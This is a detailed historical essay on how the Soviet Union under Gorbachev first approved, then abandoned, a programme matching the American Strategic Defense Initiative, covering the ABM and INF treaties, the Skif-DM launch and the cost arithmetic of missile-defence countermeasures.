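# Gorbachev's response to the Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet exit from the arms race

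## What was the arms race that Gorbachev inherited in 1985?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme for a partly space-based defence against ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced it in March 1983, and critics soon nicknamed it Star Wars. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from March 1985 until its collapse in December 1991, first approved a large programme to match SDI and then abandoned it. He also signed a treaty under which his country scrapped more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and he announced troop cuts without asking for any in return. Historians still disagree about how much SDI influenced these decisions. When Gorbachev took office, the two superpowers were competing in long-range nuclear missiles, quarrelling over shorter-range ones in Europe, and starting to argue about weapons in space.

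### Deterrence and the trouble with defences

By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other. Each also kept some of its weapons in hardened silos or aboard submarines, so that enough would survive a surprise attack for a devastating retaliation. Under this system, called deterrence by assured retaliation, neither government strikes first because doing so would bring about its own destruction. It works only while both countries remain open to attack.

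Both governments came to fear missile defences because a defence too weak to stop a first strike might still stop the retaliation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a country has 5,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 500. In an all-out attack, 4,500 warheads get through, and the defence is nearly worthless. But if the rival strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the 5,000 on the ground, only 500 remain to retaliate, and the defence can stop them all. The rival might therefore be tempted to shoot first in a crisis, which gives the other country a reason to build more warheads or to fire early.

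American analysts reasoned this way about Soviet defences in a 1983 intelligence estimate, which Podvig quotes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study of Soviet documents from the period. They doubted that Soviet commanders would trust the defences against a full American attack, but expected the commanders to see considerable value in them against a "degraded" American retaliation.

The two governments had already acted on this logic in the ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The preamble, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), describes limits on missile defence as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Each side agreed not to defend its whole territory. It could keep two local sites,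 one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept the system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, brought its site fully into operation in October 1975 and shut it down four months later. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a review by the US Congress's auditors, the site cost too much to justify once Soviet missiles each carried several independently aimed warheads.

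Article V of the ABM Treaty became central to the later quarrel over SDI. In it, each side promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* (2020) explains that, because neither side could see inside the other's laboratories, both understood the ban to begin when a component moved from the laboratory to field testing. Research was therefore legal, but the treaty's plain wording prohibited tests in orbit. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

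### Reagan's speech and the programme that followed

Reagan disliked depending on retaliation at all. In *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, Hunt and Reynolds describe his 1979 visit to the command centre in Colorado that watches for missile attacks on North America. The commanding general admitted that a single heavy Soviet missile would destroy the centre, and that he could do no more for an American city than warn it ten to fifteen minutes ahead.

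On 23 March 1983 Reagan gave a televised address on defence. About four-fifths of it concerned the need to rearm against the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). The missile shield came at the end. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", warned that the work might not be finished before the end of the century, and promised to respect the ABM Treaty. He also conceded that if a country paired defences with offensive weapons, others could see its policy as aggressive.

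Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to deprive them of an effective reply to a first strike. According to Podvig, they viewed Reagan's speech together with the modernisation of American long-range forces to make those forces better at destroying Soviet missiles on the ground, and the coming deployment of new American missiles in Europe. They were alarmed more by American intentions than by any particular weapon. Podvig found no sign in the documents that the Soviet political leadership, military or arms industry yet appreciated the scale of Reagan's project or took it into account when planning their own forces. They could hardly have done so, since the programme did not formally exist until the following year.

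Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger chartered the SDI Organization in April 1984. It took over most of the Army's advanced missile-defence work, along with other military research on lasers, particle beams and space surveillance. According to GAO, it was to develop sensors to find and track missiles, interceptors to destroy them by physical impact and, for a later stage, beam weapons. All of this was research, meant to let a president decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. A concrete design, called Phase I, emerged only in late 1986, and interceptors in orbit were a critical part of it. In June 1987 the Pentagon estimated that Phase I would cost $145.7 billion. By November 1989 the estimate had fallen to $55.3 billion, after redesigns, smaller quantities and a change in the cost models.

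Congress never appropriated that much. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists $1.4 billion for fiscal 1985, against an administration request of $1.8 billion, and a peak of about $4 billion a year in the early 1990s. GAO put the total through fiscal 1993 at $30.4 billion, including Department of Energy spending. In March 1985, then, Gorbachev faced a year-old office with a modest budget and a very ambitious goal, and the United States was years away from having anything to deploy.

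### The missiles in Europe

The missiles already in Europe were a nearer danger. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976, according to ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections. A U.S. Department of Defense history of the negotiations describes the SS-20 as mobile and easy to hide, with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km. The older missiles it replaced carried one warhead each. From Soviet territory it could reach all of Western Europe, though not the mainland United States. Weapons of this kind became known as intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF, a label that in the eventual treaty covered land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

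NATO ministers responded on 12 December 1979 by deciding to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, all with single warheads, while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. NATO (1979) justified the deployment by pointing to the gap that the SS-20 had opened. It argued that if Soviet superiority in Europe kept growing, the threat of an American nuclear response there would lose credibility.

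The Pershing II was a much worse problem for Soviet planners than the number of missiles suggests, because it could hit Soviet territory with very little warning. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) reports that the Soviet side put the time from launch to impact at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts put it at fifteen to twenty. It attributes the difference to the Warsaw Pact's slower detection of launches. Either figure left almost no time to decide whether an alarm was real. Gorbachev later compared the missiles to a pistol held to his country's head.

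The negotiations in Geneva produced no agreement. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older missiles of the same class. Soviet leaders rejected it as one-sided because they would be destroying existing missiles in exchange for planned ones. They wanted British and French nuclear forces to count on the Western side, which NATO refused. In late October 1983 Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, made a last offer. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, the Soviet Union would cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 243 to about 140, and stop adding to the 117 in Asia, if NATO cancelled its new missiles altogether. NATO went ahead with its deployment, and the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November.

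The strategic talks, on intercontinental missiles, lapsed a few weeks later. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator recalls his Soviet counterpart saying that the talks would not resume until the European problem was settled. That autumn was already tense. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and in November the KGB warned the Kremlin that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for a surprise attack.

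In November 1984 the two governments agreed to resume arms talks, and in January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko settled the format. Three parallel groups would cover strategic arms, intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), and defence and space, with the questions considered "in their interrelationship". That wording allowed for the later Soviet demand, known as the package, that cuts in both classes of missile and limits on SDI be agreed together or not at all.

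Reagan's White House thought that Soviet alarm at SDI had strengthened its negotiating position, as had the successful deployments in Europe. The Soviet insistence on including space in the talks gives some support to the view that SDI brought the Soviet Union back to negotiations, but Podvig thinks it more likely made the return harder. Soviet negotiators had long held that nobody could safely reduce missiles without limiting defences, whatever their type, and they treated space weapons as an issue to resolve before discussing cuts. Had stopping SDI been their main goal, he argues, they would have offered concessions on strategic or European missiles in return, but their positions in early 1985 were essentially those of 1983. The argument is good, but those unchanged positions would fit a leadership that did not much fear SDI or one too rigid to bargain, as Andropov died in February 1984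 and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, in March 1985.

### Who decided on weapons in Moscow

Gorbachev became General Secretary of the Communist Party on 11 March 1985, the same month formal talks resumed. The post made him head of the Politburo, the small committee of party leaders that made the final decisions on major questions. Military matters went first to the Defence Council, which Jones (1984) called the highest government body specialising in national security. It set the size of the military budget and approved new weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists, or FAS (2000). The General Staff, the planning body of the armed forces, worked out what the military needed.

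The Military-Industrial Commission sat beneath them, with members from the defence-industry ministries, the Ministry of Defence and Gosplan, the state planning agency. According to FAS, it checked whether proposed weapons were technically feasible, approved timetables from research to production, and coordinated the work. The defence-industry ministries ran the design bureaus and factories. For example, the Ministry of General Machine Building handled missiles and spacecraft, and the Ministry of Radio Industry handled missile defence and early warning.

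Many projects therefore began with designers and their ministry, who drew up a proposal. The Commission reviewed it, and the leadership approved a programme that others had already shaped. Podvig adds that the defence industry did not normally consider whether a new system would upset the nuclear balance. The leadership could still refuse a programme, but it had to overrule organised and expert advocates to do so.

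The Soviet Union was socialist in the sense that the state owned the arms plants and central planners set their output. The plants had no private shareholders who could profit from weapons orders.

### Timeline, 1983 to 1991

The dates of the missile talks follow the U.S. Department of Defense, and that of the Soviet research decision follows Podvig.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the research effort that becomes SDI |
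| August 1983 | The Soviet Union declares a moratorium on its anti-satellite tests |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the INF talks |
| April 1984 | Weinberger charters the SDI Organization |
| January 1985 | Shultz and Gromyko agree on three linked sets of talks |
| 11 March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes General Secretary |
| 15 July 1985 | Soviet leaders approve long-term research on missile defence |
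| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit ends without agreement on SDI |
| 28 February 1987 | The Soviet Union declares itself ready for a separate INF agreement |
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty in Washington |
| 1 June 1988 | The INF Treaty enters into force |
| 7 December 1988 | Gorbachev announces unilateral troop cuts at the United Nations |
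| 31 May 1991 | The three-year period for destroying INF missiles ends |
| 31 July 1991 | The two countries sign START, a treaty cutting strategic arms |
| December 1991 | Gorbachev resigns and the Soviet Union dissolves |

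## Did the Soviet Union decline to match SDI?

The Soviet Union never built a space-based missile defence, but on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the leadership approved a programme to develop one. The industry worked on it for about two years before political support fell away. The familiar account, in which Gorbachev judged SDI unworkable or unaffordable and refused to copy it, is only half right. David Hoffman gives a version of this account in *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI*, writing that weapons designers brought Gorbachev a grandiose plan for a Soviet SDI in the summer of 1985 and that Gorbachev's great contribution was deciding not to build it.

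Much of what historians know about these decisions comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile designer who joined the staff of the party's Central Committee in 1974 and helped oversee the defence industry. Kataev kept technical diaries, collected official documents and belonged to the working group that prepared Soviet arms-control positions. The Hoover Institution acquired the collection in 2002, according to its *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) quotes Hoffman's warning that the papers are not "comprehensive or systematic" and that some are fragments or drafts.

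Podvig combined them with interviews and Russian technical histories. He distrusts Soviet cost figures, so he judges a programme's size mainly by the hardware it produced and the flights it made. His evidence is strongest on what the ministries proposed and when they expected to finish it. He often has to infer from the order of events why Gorbachev agreed or changed course.

### Modest attention in 1983 and 1984

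Kataev kept the agendas of about 20 meetings that the Military-Industrial Commission held in the third quarter of 1983, months after Reagan's speech, and none dealt with the American plan. Hoffman finds that the leaders were preoccupied with the Pershing II instead. They urged the builders of Moscow's existing missile defence to adapt it to intercept Pershings. The agendas cover only one quarter, but two weapons decisions of 1984 also suggest that the American plan was not a priority.

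Skif was a project, begun in 1976, to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit. By 1984 it had produced no hardware because it lacked a suitable laser. That summer the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered a demonstration craft, Skif-D, which would carry a laser already tested on an aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars* attributes the release of money for flight hardware to Reagan's speech. Podvig found no document linking the two. He thinks the ministry more likely acted because Energia, a new rocket powerful enough to lift such a craft, was nearly ready, though he accepts that SDI made lobbying easier.

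The other decision, on 27 November 1984, started work on Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket for the MiG-31 fighter. It came two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon, which was not part of SDI. The industry won approval without needing SDI, using its usual argument that the Soviet Union must have whatever the United States had.

A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers had abandoned Terra-3, their laser for missile defence, in 1978, when it failed to reach the performance needed to stop a warhead. But internal reports also recommended further research on beam weapons, and Podvig suspects this helped the industry make its case.

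### Did SDI force Moscow back to the talks?

Lambeth and Lewis (1988), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, called SDI "pivotal" in bringing Soviet negotiators back to Geneva after the 1983 walkout. Working largely from public Soviet statements, they argued that the creation of the SDI Organization, a five-year budget plan of $26 billion and American anti-satellite tests convinced Moscow in 1984 that SDI was serious. They also noted that Moscow waited over a year after Reagan's speech before campaigning hard against SDI, which fits the absence of SDI from Kataev's agendas.

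Soviet negotiating offers between 1983 and 1985 changed only in procedure, which suggests that SDI did not force concessions. In the summer of 1984 Moscow proposed talks on banning weapons in space. Washington agreed to negotiate but wanted to include offensive missiles, and Moscow refused. At a General Staff meeting on 27 October, which Podvig considers instrumental in the decision to return to negotiations, someone suggested that the two sides could agree on missile cuts first but not carry them out until they had finished the talks on space. Soviet negotiators thus became willing to discuss missiles and space weapons side by side, but their positions on missiles stayed where they had been in 1983. Their wish to ban space weapons was not a product of SDI either, since the draft treaty they proposed in August 1983 continued earlier Soviet efforts.

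SDI did affect what Moscow asked for. According to the CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities*, Soviet negotiators opened the Geneva talks in March 1985 by proposing to ban even scientific research on "space-strike arms", a term that covered all weapons in space and any on the ground that could hit objects in orbit. The ABM Treaty did not prohibit such research. An American assessment in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* lists stopping SDI as one of Gorbachev's two principal aims in arms control. Podvig doubts that it ranked so high, because Soviet positions on missiles did not change.

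Lambeth and Lewis offer another explanation for the unchanged missile positions, that Moscow was playing for time in the hope that Western opinion would kill SDI without Moscow having to give up much. This fits the record of 1983 to 1985 about as well as Podvig's account does. SDI may therefore have been one reason Moscow returned to negotiations, but it had led to no Soviet concession on missiles by mid-1985.

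### The industry's programme

Soviet alarm grew in 1985. After Reagan praised SDI in his second inaugural address in January, the KGB told its officers abroad to make American plans for space a top priority. Kataev later recalled that his office received about ten cables a day on political, military and technical matters, and that 30 to 40 per cent of them concerned SDI and missile defence. Many only passed on press clippings. Analysts could not prove that SDI would fail, so they reported that it might work.

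Some Soviet officials also feared that SDI would be a weapon of attack. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have neglected this fear. A laser strong enough to destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground with almost no warning. Gorbachev raised this danger in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. American physicists who briefed the State Department in 1986 judged such weapons feasible but much less effective than nuclear missiles. Westwick traces much of the Soviet speculation to TsNIIMash, the analysis institute of the Ministry of General Machine Building. The ministry was campaigning for a vigorous space programme of its own and would receive the money for it.

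By the summer the ministries had combined their projects into one proposal. Hoffman puts the cost estimates in the tens of billions of roubles. Soviet leaders already worried about military spending and the nuclear confrontation, but the doubters among them had no worked-out alternative. Washington was also debating whether to abandon SALT II, the 1979 agreement limiting strategic arms, which strengthened the impression in Moscow that the treaties were falling apart.

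On 15 July 1985, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers jointly approved research on a defence with several layers, some on the ground and some in space. This was a symmetric response, an attempt to build the same kind of system as the rival. It contained two large programmes. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defences, and SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, covered space-based defences, anti-satellite weapons and studies of weapons that could strike the earth from orbit. The leaders wanted a technical and industrial base by 1995 in case they needed a full defence, but they did not commit themselves to deploying anything. SDI was also a research programme meant to prepare a later decision, so the Soviet Union was matching what the United States was actually doing at the time.

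Podvig's account shows that much of the package already existed. The table lists some of the main projects and the schedules that accompanied the decision.

| Project | Programme | Purpose | Start of work | Schedule in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | D-20 | Defence of the Moscow region | Approved in 1978 | Ready for tests in 1987 |
| A-235 | D-20 | Defence of major administrative centres and military sites | 1975 | Draft design by 1988 |
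| S-550 | D-20 | Movable defence of especially important sites | Continued a project of the early 1960s | Flight tests in 1990, deployment in 1992 |
| Skif | SK-1000 | Laser in orbit against satellites | 1976 | Mock-up in orbit as early as 1986 |
| Naryad-V | SK-1000 | Missile-launched interceptors against satellites | New in 1985 | Flight tests in 1987 |
| Kamin | SK-1000 | Space mines | New in 1985 | Flight tests from 1992 |

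SK-1000 also included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite then in progress, as well as Energia, the space shuttle Buran, the Mir space station, and satellites for communications and navigation. Podvig infers that the industry attached these projects to the response to SDI to make their funding more secure. The programme's enormous size on paper is therefore a poor guide to how much new work SDI caused or how much it strained the budget.

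Nikolai Mikhailov, who ran the leading Soviet missile-defence developer from 1987, later complained with some bitterness that the two ministries had carried their programmes through every stage of approval although most of the content simply repeated the American programme. Gruntman translates the passage in *Laser space battle station Polyus*. Podvig adds that Soviet leaders had a domestic motive for bargaining over SDI, because they could not easily resist their own industry's demand to keep up with it and doubted that they could control what the industry might deploy.

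In public, Moscow talked about countering SDI rather than matching it. In December 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*, two Soviet military writers listed possible answers to an American deployment, such as space mines, coatings to deflect lasers, and more missiles with greater accuracy. The leadership had secretly approved work on both the mines and a matching defence five months earlier. Gorbachev eventually acknowledged a Soviet analogue to SDI in an interview with the American broadcaster Tom Brokaw shortly before the 1987 Washington summit.

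### Skif-DM

The July decision brought Skif's schedule forward. Designers had planned to fly Skif-D by the end of 1987, but the leadership now wanted a craft in orbit as early as 1986, even if it was only a mock-up with little working equipment. This craft was Skif-DM, also known as Polyus. The haste suited Energia's builders, because Buran was late and they needed a payload for the rocket's first flight. According to Podvig, the industry gave the two projects priority because a successful flight would show that it could build complex systems in space, and so justify the symmetric programmes.

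The craft was 37 metres long and about 4 metres wide, and Gruntman puts its mass at about 80 tonnes. It rode on the side of the rocket because it was too big for the nose. At one stage more than 70 firms were working on Skif. Engineers turned the mock-up into a more serious experiment by adding a radar, a low-power aiming laser, balloon targets for the craft to release and track, and a system for venting a laser's exhaust gas without disturbing the aim. They worried that American observers would recognise carbon dioxide as laser exhaust, so they chose xenon and krypton, which could pass for part of a geophysics experiment. Gruntman calls the craft a prototype battle station, which is accurate in that it was a step in developing a weapon, but it carried no laser able to destroy a satellite. Smithsonian magazine reports that designers planned to fly such a laser on a later craft in 1988.

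Work on the launch pad helped delay the flight from the autumn of 1986 into 1987. In the meantime, Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik, where they quarrelled over testing missile defences in space. After that, a Soviet weapons experiment in orbit would have embarrassed Soviet negotiators. According to Podvig, the state commission in charge of the flight cancelled the release and tracking of targets and the exhaust test in February 1987. Smithsonian magazine dates the order to January and attributes it to Gorbachev's allies in the Politburo, who also wanted to rein in military spending. Podvig links it to the negotiations, citing a Central Committee decision of 26 February on the need to agree with Washington on which tests in space to allow.

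Even the reduced flight nearly did not happen. While the rocket stood on the pad, the engineers received an order to remove some of the targets, which was dropped only after they warned that working around a fuelled rocket was dangerous. Gorbachev visited the launch site in May and reportedly said that tests belonged on the ground. The rocket's chief designer begged him to stay for the launch. Lev Zaikov, the party official responsible for the defence industry, explained that he could not, because the world would say that even the General Secretary had been no help if the launch failed, and that he was stepping up the arms race if it succeeded. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment.

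Energia lifted off on 15 May 1987 and performed well. Skif-DM separated from it pointing backwards, as planned, and had to turn 180 degrees before firing its engines for the final push into orbit. Because of a software error it kept turning, so the engines fired in the wrong direction and drove the craft back into the atmosphere over the Pacific. The Soviet news agency TASS, whose release appears in *The Polyus's flight*, admitted that the payload had crashed but described Energia as a launcher for large spacecraft for scientific studies.

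Podvig found no formal decision to end Skif-D. Soviet officials usually let an unwanted project run out of money and patrons. By September all work on the new craft had stopped. Smithsonian magazine attributes much of this to the crash and the expense, which strengthened the programme's opponents. But the leadership had removed the weapons experiments months before the launch, so the crash probably hastened an end that was already coming. Podvig also sees no evidence that work on the other beam weapons in SK-1000 continued after 1987, though Westwick reports that Soviet scientists tested an X-ray laser late that year.

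D-20 declined more quietly. Its centrepiece, the A-135 system around Moscow, complied with the ABM Treaty, and Gorbachev visited the construction site of its main radar in February 1987. By then, however, new estimates gave such defences a much smaller role than the optimistic estimates of 1985 had, and the military's specifications for them were technically unrealistic. The approaching INF agreement also removed one of their main targets, the Pershing II missile. Designers intended A-135 to stop up to 35 of these missiles and A-235 up to 80. Work slowed from 1987. The military accepted A-135 for "experimental service" in December 1989, and crews finished installing its interceptors only in 1992.

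### The turn to countermeasures

In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of SDI and urged them to overcome their "obsession" with it. The practical change began on 14 October, two days after the Reykjavik summit, when the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defence what strategic forces the country would need if the two sides agreed on reductions. It also asked the military and the industry how to speed up work on countermeasures, such as modified missiles or warheads and anti-satellite weapons, that would make an American defence fail.

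The results went to the Defence Council in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") focused on making missiles harder to intercept and silos harder to destroy, while Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") focused on attacking the satellites on which SDI would depend. Together they formed an asymmetric response, which defeats or bypasses a rival's system by cheaper means instead of copying it. Like the symmetric programmes, they brought together existing work, some of it from 1984 or earlier. The ministries that ran D-20 and SK-1000 also ran these programmes, so they kept a role after the policy changed.

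Soviet estimates put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 per cent of that of D-20 and less than 1 per cent of that of SK-1000. The second comparison exaggerates the saving because SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space programme, and neither figure covers the missile improvements in Protivodeystviye. Even after substantial corrections, however, Kontseptsiya-R would still be much cheaper than either programme.

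Soviet planners never carried out the measures in Protivodeystviye, mostly because they had designed them for contingencies. A January 1987 memorandum compared four scenarios. In the first, both countries kept to SALT II and the ABM Treaty. In the second, the United States left the ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union responded by leaving SALT II. The other two assumed that each side had halved its strategic forces, with the ABM Treaty either surviving or collapsing afterwards. As long as the ABM Treaty held and talks continued, planners had no need to act. They were also in the middle of a modernisation cycle and would have had to build any new features into the missiles due in the mid-1990s.

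Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions. This is plausible for strategic missiles, but less so for the decision to separate INF from SDI, which Gorbachev announced on 28 February 1987, almost five months before the Defence Council received the two programmes. Ministries had been drafting countermeasures since the previous autumn, so Gorbachev may have known roughly what the programmes would contain. But when Alexander Yakovlev, an influential adviser, urged him in the week of the announcement to untie the package, his argument did not rest on SDI, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

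The defence industry kept some of its influence. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel IS-MU, an upgraded ground-based anti-satellite weapon, to strengthen the Soviet negotiating position. The industry replied that the country might need it against SDI satellites or as a bargaining chip, and won. IS-MU entered service in April 1991, five months after designers flew a Naryad-V interceptor on its only known anti-satellite test.

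### When Moscow let go of SDI

Podvig writes that the Soviet Union "effectively dropped the issue" of missile defence at the Washington summit, which he dates to September 1987, though the joint statement in the Reagan Library gives 7 to 10 December. The more important error is the word "dropped", since missile defence was still on the agenda there. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shultz handed over a Russian text proposing a period in which neither side would deploy defences that the ABM Treaty prohibited. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on the last day delegations were still working on the passage about defence and space.

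Gorbachev's tone had changed. When Reagan said that the United States intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev answered that he thought it would waste money and would not work, but that Reagan should go ahead if he wanted to. Aviation Week (1987) reported that the Soviets had retreated from linking SDI to START, the talks on strategic missiles, but Westwick shows that the retreat was incomplete. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Gorbachev still argued that SDI would lead to weapons able to strike the earth from space, and Soviet negotiators still tied the strategic talks to it. They dropped this link in 1989, before a meeting of foreign ministers in Wyoming. By then Washington had cut back its commitment to SDI and shifted from beam weapons to small interceptors, which could not attack the ground. Even so, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze made the concession without the approval of the five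 agency heads who normally settled Soviet arms-control positions, among them the heads of the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission.

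## Why were countermeasures thought cheaper than a matching defence?

The countermeasure programmes of 1987 were based on an argument that Soviet physicists had been making since 1983. To protect a country, a missile defence must find, identify and destroy thousands of fast objects within half an hour, and it depends on satellites that follow predictable orbits. An attacker needs to disrupt only one of these steps. The physicists concluded that the Soviet Union could use anti-satellite weapons and modified missiles to defeat an American defence for a fraction of its cost.

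### From launch to impact

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. Its engines lift it above the atmosphere during the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. It then releases its warheads, which coast through space for about 20 minutes in the midcourse phase. Re-entry, the fall back through the air, lasts about a minute.

Defenders would most like to hit a missile in the boost phase, because its exhaust is easy to see and a single hit can destroy ten warheads. But their weapons must already be close by. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roald Sagdeev, 1987*, Sagdeev, the physicist who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute and advised Gorbachev, said that a defence armed with small rockets would need a platform within about 1,000 km of any launch. Platforms would therefore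 have to circle the whole earth, and most would be out of range when a war began.

Faster-burning engines make this much worse for the defender. Suppose an interceptor flies at 6 km a second. With 200 seconds to reach a rising missile, it can cover 1,200 km. With only 100 seconds, it can cover 600 km, and the area within its reach shrinks to a quarter, so the defender needs about four times as many platforms to keep the same number in range. According to the CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987), a secret study of what an answer to SDI would cost, American intelligence agencies thought a concerted Soviet effort could produce boosters that burned for less than 100 to 125 seconds within five to seven years. Designers would need a new motor, a different fuel and a quicker way to release the warheads, and might have to give up some payload or accuracy.

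A laser beam reaches a missile almost instantly, but it must stay on the missile until the skin fails. Spinning the missile keeps any patch from staying in the beam for long. If the beam is as wide as the missile, rapid spinning cuts the average heating at any point to about a third of what the side facing the laser would otherwise receive. Heat-absorbing coatings also make the laser take longer to destroy each missile, so it destroys fewer before the engines stop. Podvig describes a more elaborate idea, the "modular missile". Designers studied giving the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, eight separate second stages, so that one target would become eight while the engines were still burning. They expected little loss of payload.

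In midcourse the defender has much more time, but it is harder to tell what to shoot at, because without air to slow it a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Soviet programmes included new decoys, warheads that were harder to detect, and ways of blinding sensors. Beam weapons are also less useful in midcourse because, as Velikhov pointed out in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), warheads are compact and built to survive the heat of re-entry.

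Once the warheads and balloons re-enter the atmosphere, the air slows the balloons and exposes the warheads. The defender can then identify its targets but has only seconds to hit them, and can protect only the area near its interceptors. A warhead can also evade an interceptor by manoeuvring off its predicted path. Soviet designers went further with Albatros, a gliding warhead meant to avoid detection by spending most of its journey inside the atmosphere, and flew it twice in 1990.

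An attacker can also add missiles until the defence runs out of interceptors, or use bombers and cruise missiles, which never enter space and which SDI could not stop. Sagdeev warned that a successful shield would move the arms race to those weapons.

The satellites were the weakest part of the defence. As Sagdeev explained, there might be only one or two hundred battle stations, their orbits would be known long before any attack, and nobody could armour their large mirrors and sensors as heavily as a warhead. Space mines, satellites that explode near others on command, could wait beside the stations in peacetime. Ground-launched rockets could attack the stations as they passed overhead. The attacker would not have to destroy them all, because only a small fraction would be above the Soviet missile fields at the moment of launch.

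Attacks on American satellites also had problems. The CIA judged that the existing Soviet anti-satellite weapon, which had to enter orbit and chase its target, was so slow that American satellites could dodge it or shoot it down. A faster rocket that climbed straight to its target would need a nuclear warhead until at least the mid-1990s, because Soviet engineers had struggled to build a good homing sensor. The CIA thought the cheapest option was to convert 200 SS-20 missiles for about 3 billion roubles, but Moscow was offering to destroy its SS-20s under the INF agreement.

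### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out the standard economic test for this contest between defence and countermeasure. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, according to the State Department, he proposed a "strategic concept" in which the superpowers would radically cut offensive nuclear arms over ten years while stabilising the relationship between offence and defence. The United States would deploy a defence only if it met three conditions, which Reagan listed in *National Security Decision Directive 261* as "military effectiveness, survivability and cost effectiveness at the margin". The defence had to work, survive a direct attack, and cost less to add to than it would cost to add enough offence to beat it.

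Comparing costs "at the margin" means counting only the next step, however much the defender has already spent. An attacker has a reason to keep adding warheads if each one costs less than the defender must pay to stop it, and a reason to give up if stopping it costs less.

The answer is sensitive to prices, as an invented example shows. Suppose one more warhead, with its share of a missile, costs the attacker $10 million. An interceptor costs the defender $4 million, and the defender fires two at each target to be fairly sure of a hit. Stopping the warhead then costs $8 million, slightly less than adding it.

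Now the attacker packs nine balloons beside the warhead at $200,000 each, or $1.8 million in all. If the defender's sensors cannot tell them from the warhead, the defender must buy 18 more interceptors for $72 million, 40 times what the attacker spent on the balloons. The attacker can do the same on every missile.

If the sensors can pick out the decoys, the result reverses. The attacker has wasted $1.8 million, and stopping a warhead costs $8 million, as it would without decoys. But the sensors must be very accurate. If they mistake a fraction *f* of the decoys for warheads, the decoys cost the defender *f* × $72 million, which is less than the $1.8 million the attacker spent on them only if *f* is below 2.5 per cent. The sensors must also not mistake real warheads for balloons.

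The cost advantage can also reverse in the boost phase. At the same prices, a missile with ten warheads costs $100 million, and two interceptors can stop it for $8 million. If only one orbiting interceptor in ten is within range, the defender must buy 20 for $80 million, which is still less than the missile costs. If the attacker halves the burn time, only one in 40 is within range, and the defender needs 80 for $320 million. The defence then costs more than the missile unless the new engines more than triple the missile's price.

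American planners knew about the decoy problem. They intended the second stage of SDI, due between 1996 and 1998, to include sensors for "interactive discrimination", which means disturbing each object, for example with a beam, and observing how it reacts. The whole defence would then depend on a few delicate satellites, which an attacker would try to destroy first, so survivability mattered as much as cost.

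The cost condition became official policy in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 172* (1985). In an internal memorandum that the State Department later published, an official credited the criteria with protecting SDI from the charge that it was destabilising, but noted that Weinberger had never been enthusiastic about them, especially the one on cost. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, some of Weinberger's subordinates suspected Nitze of wanting to trade SDI away for an arms agreement.

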